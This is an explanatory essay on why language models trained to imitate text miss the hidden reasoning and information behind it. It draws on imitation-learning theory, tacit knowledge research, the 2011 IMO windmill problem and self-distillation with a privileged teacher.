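# Text records conclusions while omitting the hidden steps of human reasoning

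## How a system learns by imitating what people wrote

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how it is likely to continue. It learns to do this from existing writing, such as books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Most of that writing records its authors' conclusions and leaves out their scratch work, their failed approaches, many of the facts they had in front of them, and the skills they could not have put into words. The model therefore learns from the results of human reasoning without much of what produced them. Several fields bear on how much this limits the model, and some of the most useful work comes from robotics and self-driving cars, where engineers met the same problem with recorded actions instead of text.

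Here, the expert is the person or program whose outputs a system learns to reproduce, and the imitator is the system that learns. The expert does not have to be good at the task.

### Predicting the next piece of text

The first stage of training a language model is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the procedure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the training program looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The program does this for every token in the training text, averages the penalties, and adjusts the model so that the average falls. In symbols,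 the quantity to minimise is

```
L = −(1/T) Σ log p(aₜ | hₜ)
```

Here aₜ is the token at position t, hₜ is the history (everything before it), T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the imitator assigned to aₜ given hₜ. L is the average of −log p over the tokens the expert wrote.

The average is lowest when the imitator's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If seven in ten writers continue a passage one way and three in ten another, the best possible imitator assigns those continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or why its author wrote it.

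This objective is simple but important. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of using a predictor trained on a very large body of data.

Behavioural cloning is the same kind of learning applied to actions. A person drives a car while a computer records the camera images and the driver's actions. A neural network then learns to predict the driver's action from the camera image by ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded action as the right answer. It learns only from these demonstrations and receives no score for driving well. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace behavioural cloning back to 1964.

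In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain how next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the consequence is that the token is added to the text. The formula above therefore applies to both. Text is in some ways the easier case, because the outcome of appending a token is certain, unlike that of steering a car. A language model can also usually take in all the text so far, while a driving system may get only a single camera frame, but neither has access to the expert's thoughts.

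### What lies behind the text

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a lawn sprinkler to introduce the statistical terms for causes missing from the data. Suppose a farmer runs the sprinkler mostly in the dry season and logs sprinkler use and rain, but not the season. The season is then a latent variable, which means it influenced the data but isn't recorded in them. It is also a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes one look informative about the other. In this log, an entry with the sprinkler on suggests there was little rain. If a visitor turns the sprinkler on by hand, that suggests nothing about the rain, because the season didn't influence the visitor's choice.

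The visitor's act is an intervention, written do(a), which sets an action from outside. The probability of rain given that the sprinkler is on, p(rain | on), differs from p(rain | do(on)), the probability of rain when an intervention turns the sprinkler on. Kaddour and colleagues explain the difference using a full model that multiplies four probabilities: the season, the sprinkler given the season, rain given the season, and slippery pavement given the sprinkler and rain. Intervening on the sprinkler removes the second factor and leaves the other three unchanged.

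Writing works like the farmer's log. When a doctor writes "start antibiotics" in a patient's file, a reader can infer that the doctor probably saw signs of infection. The reader can't infer this if the same words come from a model that is imitating doctors and saw no patient. If the model then treats its own output as evidence of infection, it makes the error that researchers call self-delusion.

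For text, the chain of causes runs like this:

```
situation → hidden thoughts and knowledge → written text
```

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, write a version of it for mathematics. A question q leads to a series of latent thoughts z₁, …, z_K, and these together produce the solution steps s₁, …, sₙ and the answer a. The training data contain q, the steps and the answer. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) extends the picture to human writing on the web in general, which it treats as a compressed representation of an underlying thought process. An imitator that sees only the two ends of the chain learns

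```
p(text | situation) = Σ_z p(text | z, situation) · p(z | situation)
```

This is a sum over every set of thoughts z that could have led to the text, each weighted by how common it is in that situation. Both papers use the chain as a simplified model of the data. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, for instance, represents the hidden thoughts as further text, which works better for an unwritten line of algebra than for the look of a patient's skin.

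### Hidden information and hidden computation

The middle of the chain contains two very different kinds of things. One is hidden information, which consists of facts the expert had that the imitator cannot work out from what it sees. For example, a restaurant review mentions that the soup arrived cold. The reviewer knew this from tasting it, but an imitator given only the restaurant's name, menu and prices could not work it out, however long it thought.

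Hidden computation consists of steps that the imitator could work out from what it sees, given enough work. Xiang and colleagues give the expression

```
(x² − 1)(x + 1) / (x³ − x) − 1/x,   evaluated at x = π
```

The expression simplifies to (x + 1)/x − 1/x, which equals 1, so the question contains everything needed to find the answer. But predicting that answer in one go takes a lot of computation. Xiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude models of the time never got it right when they answered straight away, and that writing out the intermediate steps helped considerably.

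Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make the distinction mathematically exact in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They open with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In classical information theory, these messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are close to useless to anyone who can't. Xu and colleagues therefore define a quantity H_V(Y | X), the lowest average of minus log p that any predictor from a limited family V can reach when it predicts Y from X, where p is the probability it gives to the actual value of Y. If V includes every conceivable predictor, this becomes the ordinary conditional entropy H(Y | X), which is the uncertainty about Y that remains even with unlimited computation.

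Let Y be the next token and X the history. Then H_V is the lowest loss that an imitator of a given kind could ever reach, and it splits into two parts:

```
H_V(Y | X) = H(Y | X) + [ H_V(Y | X) − H(Y | X) ]
```

The first part comes from hidden information and from writers' arbitrary choices, such as which of two synonyms to use. The part in brackets, which is never negative, comes from hidden computation. A better imitator can shrink the part in brackets, but no imitator working from the same inputs can shrink the first part.

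Nobody can tell from the loss alone which part is which. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, illustrate this with pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of random-looking bits. If the seed is 256 bits long and the output is a million, the true uncertainty is only 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with realistic computing power, the uncertainty is nearly the full million bits, provided the generator is cryptographically secure. So almost all the apparent randomness comes from hidden computation, but in practice the observer can predict the output no better than if the information were missing. Most human reasoning is presumably far easier to reverse than a cipher, but how much of it a reader can recover still depends on how much computing the reader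 can do.

By thinking more, a system can fill in reasoning steps that a text leaves out, but if the text leaves out information the writer relied on, the system has to get it elsewhere, such as from another document, a measurement, an experiment, or a question to the expert.

Readers can recover some false starts and tacit skills from text but not others, and these are the two omissions people mention most often. A mathematician's abandoned attempt at a proof is hidden computation, because anyone can try the same approach and watch it fail. But a chemist's abandoned attempt may have failed because of a contaminated bottle, which nobody can deduce from the published recipe. A native speaker's feel for word order shows up in everything the speaker writes, so a reader with enough text can extract it, but a baker's feel for when dough is ready depends on touch and isn't in the recipe.

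### Why low error on recorded examples is not enough

Training measures the imitator's error in situations that the expert produced, but in use the imitator meets situations that its own earlier outputs helped to produce. This difference is called distribution shift. For example, a system trained on recordings of a human driver might let the car drift slightly towards the kerb. Because the human seldom drifted, the camera's view is now rare in the recordings, so the system's next prediction is worse and the car drifts further.

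*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) is the classic statement of how badly an imitator's mistakes can compound. If an imitator errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε in the worst case, rather than Tε. The paper cites the example of predicting each symbol in a sequence from the one before. With two possible symbols, a single mistake can make every later symbol wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. At an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one if the imitator is given the correct previous symbol each time.

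Newer theory narrows the conditions under which this happens. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that when behavioural cloning uses the logarithmic loss given above, the shortfall from the expert need not grow with the length of the task, as long as the total reward stays within a fixed range and the family of models being trained includes one that behaves exactly as the expert does. The paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agree with the proof, and its results on language generation mostly do.

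The second condition, that the model family contains the expert, is the more fragile one. Rohatgi and colleagues find that without it, the error can again grow with the length of the sequence. If the best model in the family differs from the expert by ε² (on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions), next-token prediction can produce a model that differs by an amount of order ε²H, where H is the sequence length. They give two reasons why the family might not contain the expert, which roughly match the distinction above. In robotics, the expert may have acted on hidden information that the imitator cannot observe. In language modelling, the model may have too little capacity to represent what the writers did, and long hidden computation is one way this can happen.

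Testing an imitator on recordings held back from training can miss the problem entirely. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. Of two imitators, only one received the car's recent path as an extra input. It predicted the held-back human actions better, but on the road it covered a little over half the distance of the other and collided about twice as often, although the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, in which the imitator predicts the expert's action from something that accompanies it but doesn't cause it.

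The account so far describes a pure imitator, but present-day language models are pure imitators for only part of their training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, separates pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, from reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Kaplan credits the second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. A limit on imitation therefore applies first to the pretrained model, and whether the finished model has the same limit depends on what later training adds. Raschka thinks pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it. He includes supervised fine-tuning in that later training, but it is also imitation, with the same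 loss as pretraining and a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

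## What a finished text leaves out

Writers leave out their reasoning for several reasons, which affect how much of it a reader could recover. Sometimes they know what they did but cut it from the finished text. Sometimes they know how to do something but can't put it into words, and sometimes they never noticed the step. A school mathematics competition provides a good example of the first case, because there is both a finished solution and a minute-by-minute record of people looking for one.

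### The windmill problem

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students from around the world work on six problems over two days, each worth up to seven marks. The second problem in 2011 starts with a finite set of at least two points on a plane, no three of them in a straight line. A line passes through one of the points and turns clockwise about it until it meets another. That point becomes the new pivot, the line keeps turning the same way until it meets another point, and so on for ever. Students must show that, for some choice of starting point and line, every point will be the pivot infinitely many times.

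The selection committee's solution, in the IMO (2011) shortlist, needs no advanced mathematics. For an odd number of points it goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose a starting line through one of the points, with half of the remaining points on each side.
2. Colour one side of the line orange and the other blue, and let the colours turn with the line. When the pivot changes from point T to point U, T ends up on the side where U was. The number of points on each side therefore never changes.
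3. After half a turn, the line is parallel to its starting position. Only one line in that direction passes through a point and has equal numbers on both sides, so the line must be back where it began, with its colours swapped.
4. Every point except the starting one has now changed colour. A point can change colour only if the line meets it, which makes it the pivot. Each half turn therefore uses every point, and the turning never ends.

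An even number of points needs only a small adjustment.

Xiang and colleagues, who use the problem to illustrate the hidden thoughts behind a proof, say there were more than 600 participants and only a handful of solutions. The IMO's own record lists 563 contestants from 101 countries, 22 of whom earned full marks on the problem. Another 390 scored zero, and 124 scored one mark. In the UK IMO Register's *IMO 2011* (2011), a British contestant explains that markers gave this "charity mark" for proving a trivial fact about the windmill's cycle. The IMO's results by country total 368 marks on the problem, an average of 0.65 out of seven per contestant.

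Xiang and colleagues have the details slightly wrong but are right about the difficulty. Sanderson and Verma (2019) point out in *The unexpectedly hard windmill question (2011 IMO, Q2)* that more than twice as many contestants fully solved the third problem, which should have been harder. Five of the six contestants who solved the sixth and hardest problem failed to solve the windmill question.

People who had the solution in front of them misjudged how hard the problem was. Smith (2011), in *The 2011 IMO in the Netherlands*, recalls inventing the problem and trying it on a few British olympiad experts, none of whom solved it. The selection committee, whose shortlist included the solutions, then gave it a label that Smith considered fit for an easy or easy-to-medium problem. Sanderson and Verma make a similar observation about their own readers. Counting the points on each side seems obvious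 once someone has suggested it, but the solution does not explain why anyone would think of counting them.

### How people found the solution

The day after the contestants attempted the problem, the mathematician Terence Tao posted it on a public blog (*Minipolymath3 project*, 2011). He invited anyone to work on it in the comments, asked them not to look up the answer, and encouraged them to post thoughts that were only partly conclusive. The comments are timestamped, so a reader can follow the search for a solution.

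Within ten minutes, several people had noticed the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. A line that starts along the edge of the hull goes round the outside and never reaches the points inside. One participant proposed removing the hull, then the hull of the remaining points, and so on, and proving the result layer by layer. Someone else objected that the line kept switching between layers in no obvious order.

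Other participants treated the changes of pivot as a network and looked for a loop that included every point. They then found abstract rules that had the same network structure but no such loop, so a proof had to use the geometry somehow. A few people thought they had a counterexample, a triangle with one extra point in the middle. They had pictured a half-line extending from the pivot in one direction, but the problem uses a full line. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, suspect that the word "windmill" misled them, because a windmill's sails extend one way from the centre.

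Twenty-seven minutes in, somebody tentatively remarked that one can always find a line that splits the points into two nearly equal sets. Another participant, Thomas H, replied that this was surely true and asked how it could help. About twenty minutes later, another participant noticed that the number of points on each side seemed to stay constant. A third combined these observations into a solution 74 minutes after the start. Five minutes later, Thomas H posted the same solution, having missed the first one.

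The finished proof keeps the equal split and the constant count but omits the hull, the network, the misreading, and the 47 minutes when the key fact was in the thread but nobody had worked out how to use it. Martin and Pease sorted the thread's 174 comments, from 27 participants, by their main activity. A third gave examples or counterexamples, a fifth made conjectures, and only 24 per cent developed the proof and its concepts. Even that figure probably overstates how much of the thread led to the finished proof, since the comment Martin and Pease use to illustrate work on the proof proposes removing successive hulls, an idea the finished proof doesn't use.

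The written solution also changes the order of the reasoning. It opens with a line that halves the points, and the reason for choosing it appears only near the end. As Xiang and colleagues observe, a writer has to know the full approach before writing the first step. A model that predicts the proof from left to right has to produce that step without having done the search.

### What writers tidy away

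Scientists do something similar. In a BBC talk, the biologist Peter Medawar complained that research papers give a false picture of research. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, Medawar (1964) answered yes, because the standard format misrepresents the thinking that led to the work. He did not mean that scientists misreport their facts.

In that format, the results come first, as though the scientist had gathered them with no idea what to expect. The author appears to wonder what they mean only afterwards, in the discussion. Medawar thought this was backwards. Scientists begin with a guess, which guides which experiments they do, which methods they discard and which observations they treat as relevant. The paper instead presents the hypothesis as though it came from the evidence. Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first and to stop being ashamed of their guesswork.

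He admitted to exaggerating somewhat, and the talk relies on his experience as a scientist and on the philosophy of science rather than a survey of papers. But he noted that editors often insist on the format. If he is right, the omission is systematic, and an imitator can't correct for it by reading more papers of the same kind.

When mathematicians write up a proof, they also lose some of the ways they explain it in person. Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that one specialist can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in minutes. Explaining it to the rest of the subfield takes an hour's talk, and writing it down takes 15 or 20 pages. He attributed the difference to the means of communication. Mathematicians draw pictures and wave their hands when they talk, but in papers they translate their ideas into symbols and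 logic, which readers then try to translate back.

Even the longest version of the proof may contain every logical step and still lack the picture that made the argument clear to its author. Sometimes the author has no such picture either. Martin and Pease quote the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who once published a theorem in topology without understanding why it was true. Years later, he and his colleagues built a more general theory in which the reason became obvious. Nobody could have recovered that understanding by reconstructing Atiyah's thinking from the original paper, because he didn't have it yet.

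### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

With enough patience, an author could restore most of the steps that a finished text leaves out. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). For instance, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how they do it.

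Polanyi's best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. Cyclists who start to fall to one side steer towards that side, along a curve whose tightness depends on their speed and how far they are leaning. Most don't know they follow this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. But a physicist can write the rule down, so something can be tacit for the person doing it and still be possible to describe.

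In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories by studying groups trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The difficulty was passing electricity evenly through the gas, because at that pressure it tends to form an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory had a working version in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970, after which many other laboratories tried to build their own.

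The project suited Collins because it was small and had a clear test of success, which was whether the laser worked. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built one of the simpler designs could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed the scientists at length about whom they had learned from and how.

He found no laboratory that had succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Contact with a go-between who knew about the laser but had never built one was not enough, and some laboratories failed even with good contacts. The builders could not list everything that made their lasers work, because they did not know which details mattered.

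Collins studied a small set of laboratories and could not assign them at random to learn from papers or from people. Some scientists also kept details from rivals, so ordinary secrecy explains part of what the papers left out. Even so, a similar difficulty arose with sapphire crystals. Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating crystal loses. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, which is easy to write down, but the exact way of doing it was too subtle to describe. The Western measurements succeeded only after a group from Glasgow had visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team had visited Glasgow.

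Collins believed that all knowledge, including algebra, has a tacit part. To solve an equation, a student has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in print but may stand for a different number in the next equation. Teachers never list such rules, and Collins doubted that a complete list was possible. Taber (2013) explains in a review of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that Collins later argued that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to any individual in it.

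An imitator can pick up the unstated rules for using x from enough written examples, as it can a native speaker's feel for word order. But the right way to grease a silk thread, like a baker's feel for dough, mostly doesn't show up in text.

### Can people report their own thinking?

To record everything, a writer would also have to know how they reached their conclusions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often don't. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

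Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment from 1931 that comes closer to mathematical discovery. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging as he walked past, and many of them solved the problem within a minute. Few said the idea came from the swinging cord. A psychology professor instead described a sudden image of monkeys swinging through trees.

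Nisbett and Wilson described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked them to guess what would influence people's responses. Their guesses were much like the explanations participants had given for their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had no special insight into the causes and were relying on the same common-sense theories as everyone else.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was too sweeping. From a review of earlier research, they proposed that people can report whatever they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while working on a puzzle can say which moves they are considering. But if a researcher asks afterwards why they did something, they may have forgotten the cause or never noticed it, so they make up a plausible answer. According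 to Ericsson and Simon, many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson had collected came from questions of this kind.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's performance, while asking them to explain their thinking did change it. People's reports of their thinking are therefore most reliable when they give them during a task or straight after it, about things they were attending to, and without having to justify themselves. Writing up a result months later meets almost none of these conditions.

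Both sides accept that people can often report what they were thinking about, but give reasons to doubt that people know what made them think of it. The participant who first mentioned a line that halves the points could describe the line, but might have struggled to say where the idea came from. Martin and Pease quote an interview in which Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, said of his new ideas that "it's a mystery where that comes from".

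Practice makes it harder for people to explain how they do a task, because they stop attending to steps that have become automatic. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked a small group of trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. When the surgeons described the procedure freely from memory, they left out most of the decisions it required. Structured interviews, in which the interviewer pressed for the choices at each stage and the reasons for them, produced much fuller accounts.

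The study judged completeness against what experts had said in interviews, so it could not detect decisions that no surgeon mentioned and may understate the problem. It also covered only spoken descriptions of one operation. Written manuals may be more complete because their authors can revise them and ask colleagues to check them. Still, the finding suggests that instructions are likely to explain what to do better than how to decide when to do it.

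### Writing that keeps the mistakes

Some writing does preserve the search for a solution. The blog thread discusses how the usual approaches to the windmill problem fail. It is a counterexample to the statement by Xiang and colleagues that the internet has plenty of solutions to the problem but little or no discussion of those failures, and it had been public for more than a decade when they wrote.

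MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer each other's questions, had about 40,000 conversations after three years. Martin and Pease examined a sample and found that in 37 per cent of the discussions somebody acknowledged and corrected an error. They counted only errors that people discussed, and excluded answers that refuted a conjecture when the question was whether it held. Many contributors also signalled uncertainty with phrases such as "I may be wrong but".

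Martin and Pease call this the "backstage" of mathematics, as opposed to the "frontstage" of papers and textbooks. Other fields have a backstage too. Programmers discuss faulty code and store the corrected version next to the old one, lecturers correct their blackboard mistakes aloud, and scientists keep laboratory notebooks, although few of those reach the web. An imitator trained on a broad collection of text will see some of this backstage work as well as polished conclusions.

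Detailed records of hard research are scarcer. Tao's thread resembled, on a smaller scale, the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work together on unsolved problems in public. Timothy Gowers, who started them in 2009, thought the initial project might be the first fully documented account of how people solved a serious research problem, including the dead ends. The discussion ran to about 800 comments, and Martin and Pease note that newcomers could find it hard to follow.

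Even a thread like this contains only what people chose to post. Thomas H asked what use an equal split could be, and 51 minutes later posted a proof based on it. In between, he commented several times on other approaches but didn't explain what changed his mind. The thread also doesn't settle whether the abandoned approaches could have worked. After announcing the solution, Tao wondered whether the inductive strategy could still succeed, but most participants had stopped pursuing it once they had a proof.

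## When the writer knew something the imitator cannot see

Hidden information, such as an instrument reading that the writer saw but didn't record, limits even a perfect imitator. The imitator can learn only the average of what the writer would have done, taken over everything the writer might have known.

### What a perfect imitator learns

Let z stand for what the imitator sees, such as the text so far, and R for the hidden information. A is what the expert writes or does next. The expert sees both z and the particular value r that R takes, and chooses a with probability q(a | z, r). The imitator's probability, p(a | z), can't depend on r. Its best possible prediction is

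```
p*(a | z) = Σ_r P(r | z) · q(a | z, r)
```

Here P(r | z) is how often the hidden information takes the value r in cases that look like z to the imitator. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved this for agents acting in simulated worlds and called it policy averaging. The imitation gap is how far even the best imitator falls short of the expert because it lacks information the expert had.

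The proof is short, and Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, give a version for language models. The imitator's loss is the average of −log p(A | z). Because p doesn't depend on r, the loss depends only on how often the expert chooses each action overall, and that frequency is p*(a | z). So

```
loss = −Σ_a p*(a|z) log p(a|z)
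     = −Σ_a p*(a|z) log p*(a|z)  +  Σ_a p*(a|z) log [ p*(a|z) / p(a|z) ]
```

The first term on the second line doesn't involve p, so the imitator can't change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p is from p*. It is never negative and equals zero only when p and p* are the same, so the imitator does best by setting p = p*.

What remains is the first term, H(A | z), the uncertainty about the expert's action for someone who knows only z. An imitator that also saw R could reduce the loss to H(A | z, R). The difference is the cost of not seeing R:

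```
I(A; R | z) = H(A | z) − H(A | z, R)
```

This is the conditional mutual information between A and R, which measures how much learning R would reduce uncertainty about A for someone who already knows z. It is zero if the expert would behave the same way whatever R was. It does not depend on the imitator's probabilities, so a larger model or more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

### An engineer and a missing fault code

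Suppose a factory machine stops. An engineer connects a code reader, sees one of two fault codes, and writes a recommendation in the maintenance log. One code turns up in 70 per cent of cases and always calls for fix A, and the other turns up in 30 per cent and always calls for fix B. The log describes the symptoms, which are identical for both faults, but leaves out the code.

An ideal imitator trained on this log gives fix A a probability of 0.7 and fix B a probability of 0.3. The engineer has no uncertainty after reading the code, so the whole of the imitator's remaining loss comes from the hidden information:

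```
I(A; R | z) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits
```

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The engineer is always right, but if the imitator samples its recommendations from these probabilities, as language models usually do, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. If it always recommends fix A, it is right 70 per cent of the time but fails on every machine that needs fix B.

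Now suppose the log also records whether a temperature alarm sounded. The alarm sounds in 90 per cent of the cases that need fix B and 10 per cent of those that need fix A. The probability of fix B rises from 0.30 to 0.79 if the alarm sounded, and the probability of fix A rises from 0.70 to 0.95 if it did not.

| What the log shows | Remaining loss | Right if it samples | Right if it picks the likelier fix |
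|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 0.88 bits | 58% | 70% |
| Symptoms and alarm | 0.43 bits | 83% | 90% |
| Symptoms and fault code | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |

The engineer doesn't use the alarm to decide, but it roughly halves the loss because it gives partial information about the code. In general, if a hint C is related to the expert's action only through R, it shrinks the gap by I(A; C | z), the information C gives about the action given z.

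The imitator can also get the hint from what happens after it starts to act. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car trained on recordings of their driving doesn't have the forecast, but it can learn about the ice from how the car handles on the road. It must not treat its own speed as evidence that the road is clear, an error that can grow over many steps.

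Sometimes the imitator can see everything it needs. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review, describes a driving system called *Learning by Cheating*, in which one program learns to drive with access to the exact layout of the scene. A second program then imitates it using only a camera. This works because the camera image shows what the first program knew, so little of R is hidden.

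### When the average is a bad plan

An imitator that is right 58 or 70 per cent of the time can still do very badly, because an average of good decisions can be worse than any sensible decision. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game of doors. The first door has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it, and the others are unlocked. One of the unlocked doors, chosen at random each time, has a reward of 2, and the rest have a penalty of 2.

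In a task with three unlocked doors and one with a combination lock, an expert who knows which unlocked door has the reward always opens that one. The imitator lacks this knowledge and sees the expert open each unlocked door equally often, so it picks one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It would do better to learn the combination by trial and error and take the reward of 1 behind the locked door every time, but it can't learn this from the expert, who never touches that door.

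In a second example, a corridor has a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The imitator can see only the squares next to it, so it steps left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. If each end is ten squares away at the start, this random walk takes 81 steps on average, whereas walking steadily in either direction would take nine.

In both games, the imitator needs to find something out, but the expert already knows it and so never demonstrates how. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies this missing exploration as the reason straightforward imitation performs badly. The maintenance log also lacks this exploration. Someone who sees only the symptoms should ask for the fault code, but an engineer who has just read the code has no reason to write that question down. A language model trained on a wide range of text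 will have seen people ask such questions elsewhere, for example on repair forums, but the engineer's own records teach it to answer straight away.

### When imitation works despite hidden causes

Hidden information doesn't always make an imitator's results worse. Suppose the engineer chooses between two equally good brands of replacement part according to which is in the van. An imitator can't predict the brand, so it has the same kind of leftover loss as before, but its repairs work just as often. So the size of the loss doesn't show whether the imitator's results will suffer.

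Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when they will. Their example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic, which show the speeds and positions of the cars (Z) and the driver's acceleration (X), but not the tail light of the car in front (L), which the driver also watches. Y is how well things turn out. The arrows below point from causes to effects.

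```
Imitation fails:   Z → L,  Z → X,  L → X,  Z → Y,  X → Y,  L → Y
Imitation works:   Z → L,  Z → X,  L → X,  Z → Y,  X → Y
```

The two graphs differ only in the arrow from the tail light to the outcome. In the first graph, the right acceleration depends on whether the car in front is braking. Zhang and colleagues give a simple version in which every quantity has two possible values and the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the drone sees. The driver always succeeds, but an imitator that perfectly reproduces the driver's behaviour given Z succeeds only half the time.

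In the second graph, the light affects the outcome only through what the driver does. The imitator can copy how often the driver chooses each action for a given Z, and its outcomes will then have the same distribution as the driver's.

The general test starts by deleting every arrow that leaves the action. Imitation is possible if and only if some set of variables that the imitator can see blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion. "Possible" here means that the imitator can match the expert's distribution of outcomes in every situation consistent with the graph. When the criterion fails, the imitator may still succeed in a particular case, and Zhang and colleagues provide an algorithm that uses the recorded frequencies to look for such cases.

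The criterion also shows that extra context can hurt. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues added to the recordings the braking of a car in the left-hand lane, whose driver responded to the same tail light and also to the weather, which affected the outcome. An imitator that ignored this car matched the expert's outcomes almost exactly, with an error of 0.0018, while one that used all the available information had an error of 0.29. The second imitator copied the link between the two cars, so its actions depended on the weather, although the expert's did not.

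*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to series of actions and proves that it is still necessary. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) accounts for influences that operate only in some circumstances. All these results need a causal graph. Nobody has one for the web, where the hidden causes differ from one document to the next, though an engineer might draw one for a motorway.

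### A language model as its own informed teacher

In 2026, researchers deliberately created the same problem in language models using on-policy self-distillation, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced to improve mathematical reasoning. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are copies of the same model, but the teacher also sees a worked solution. The teacher is called privileged because the solution won't be available when the student is used.

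Robert and Qader describe the procedure step by step.

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt, with a limit of 1,024 tokens in the original version.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The training program measures the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at each position and averages the results.
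4. It adjusts the student to reduce that average. The teacher stays fixed.

The method is on-policy because the student learns from situations it produced itself, which avoids the distribution shift of ordinary imitation. It also provides guidance at every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives a whole attempt a single score for its final answer. It doesn't need a larger model as the teacher.

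But the student can't see the solution, so the averaging result applies. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, split the loss accordingly:

```
loss = (divergence of the student from the average teacher)
       + I(next token; solution | problem, text so far)
```

Training can't reduce the second term. Yang and colleagues argue that it nevertheless does harm, because each update uses one particular solution rather than the average over all possible ones. Each update combines a pull towards the average teacher with a deviation specific to that solution. The pull weakens as the student gets closer to the average, but the deviations don't shrink, so they eventually dominate. Since the student can't see the solutions, it can follow the deviations only by memorising links between particular problems and their solutions, which Yang and colleagues call leakage.

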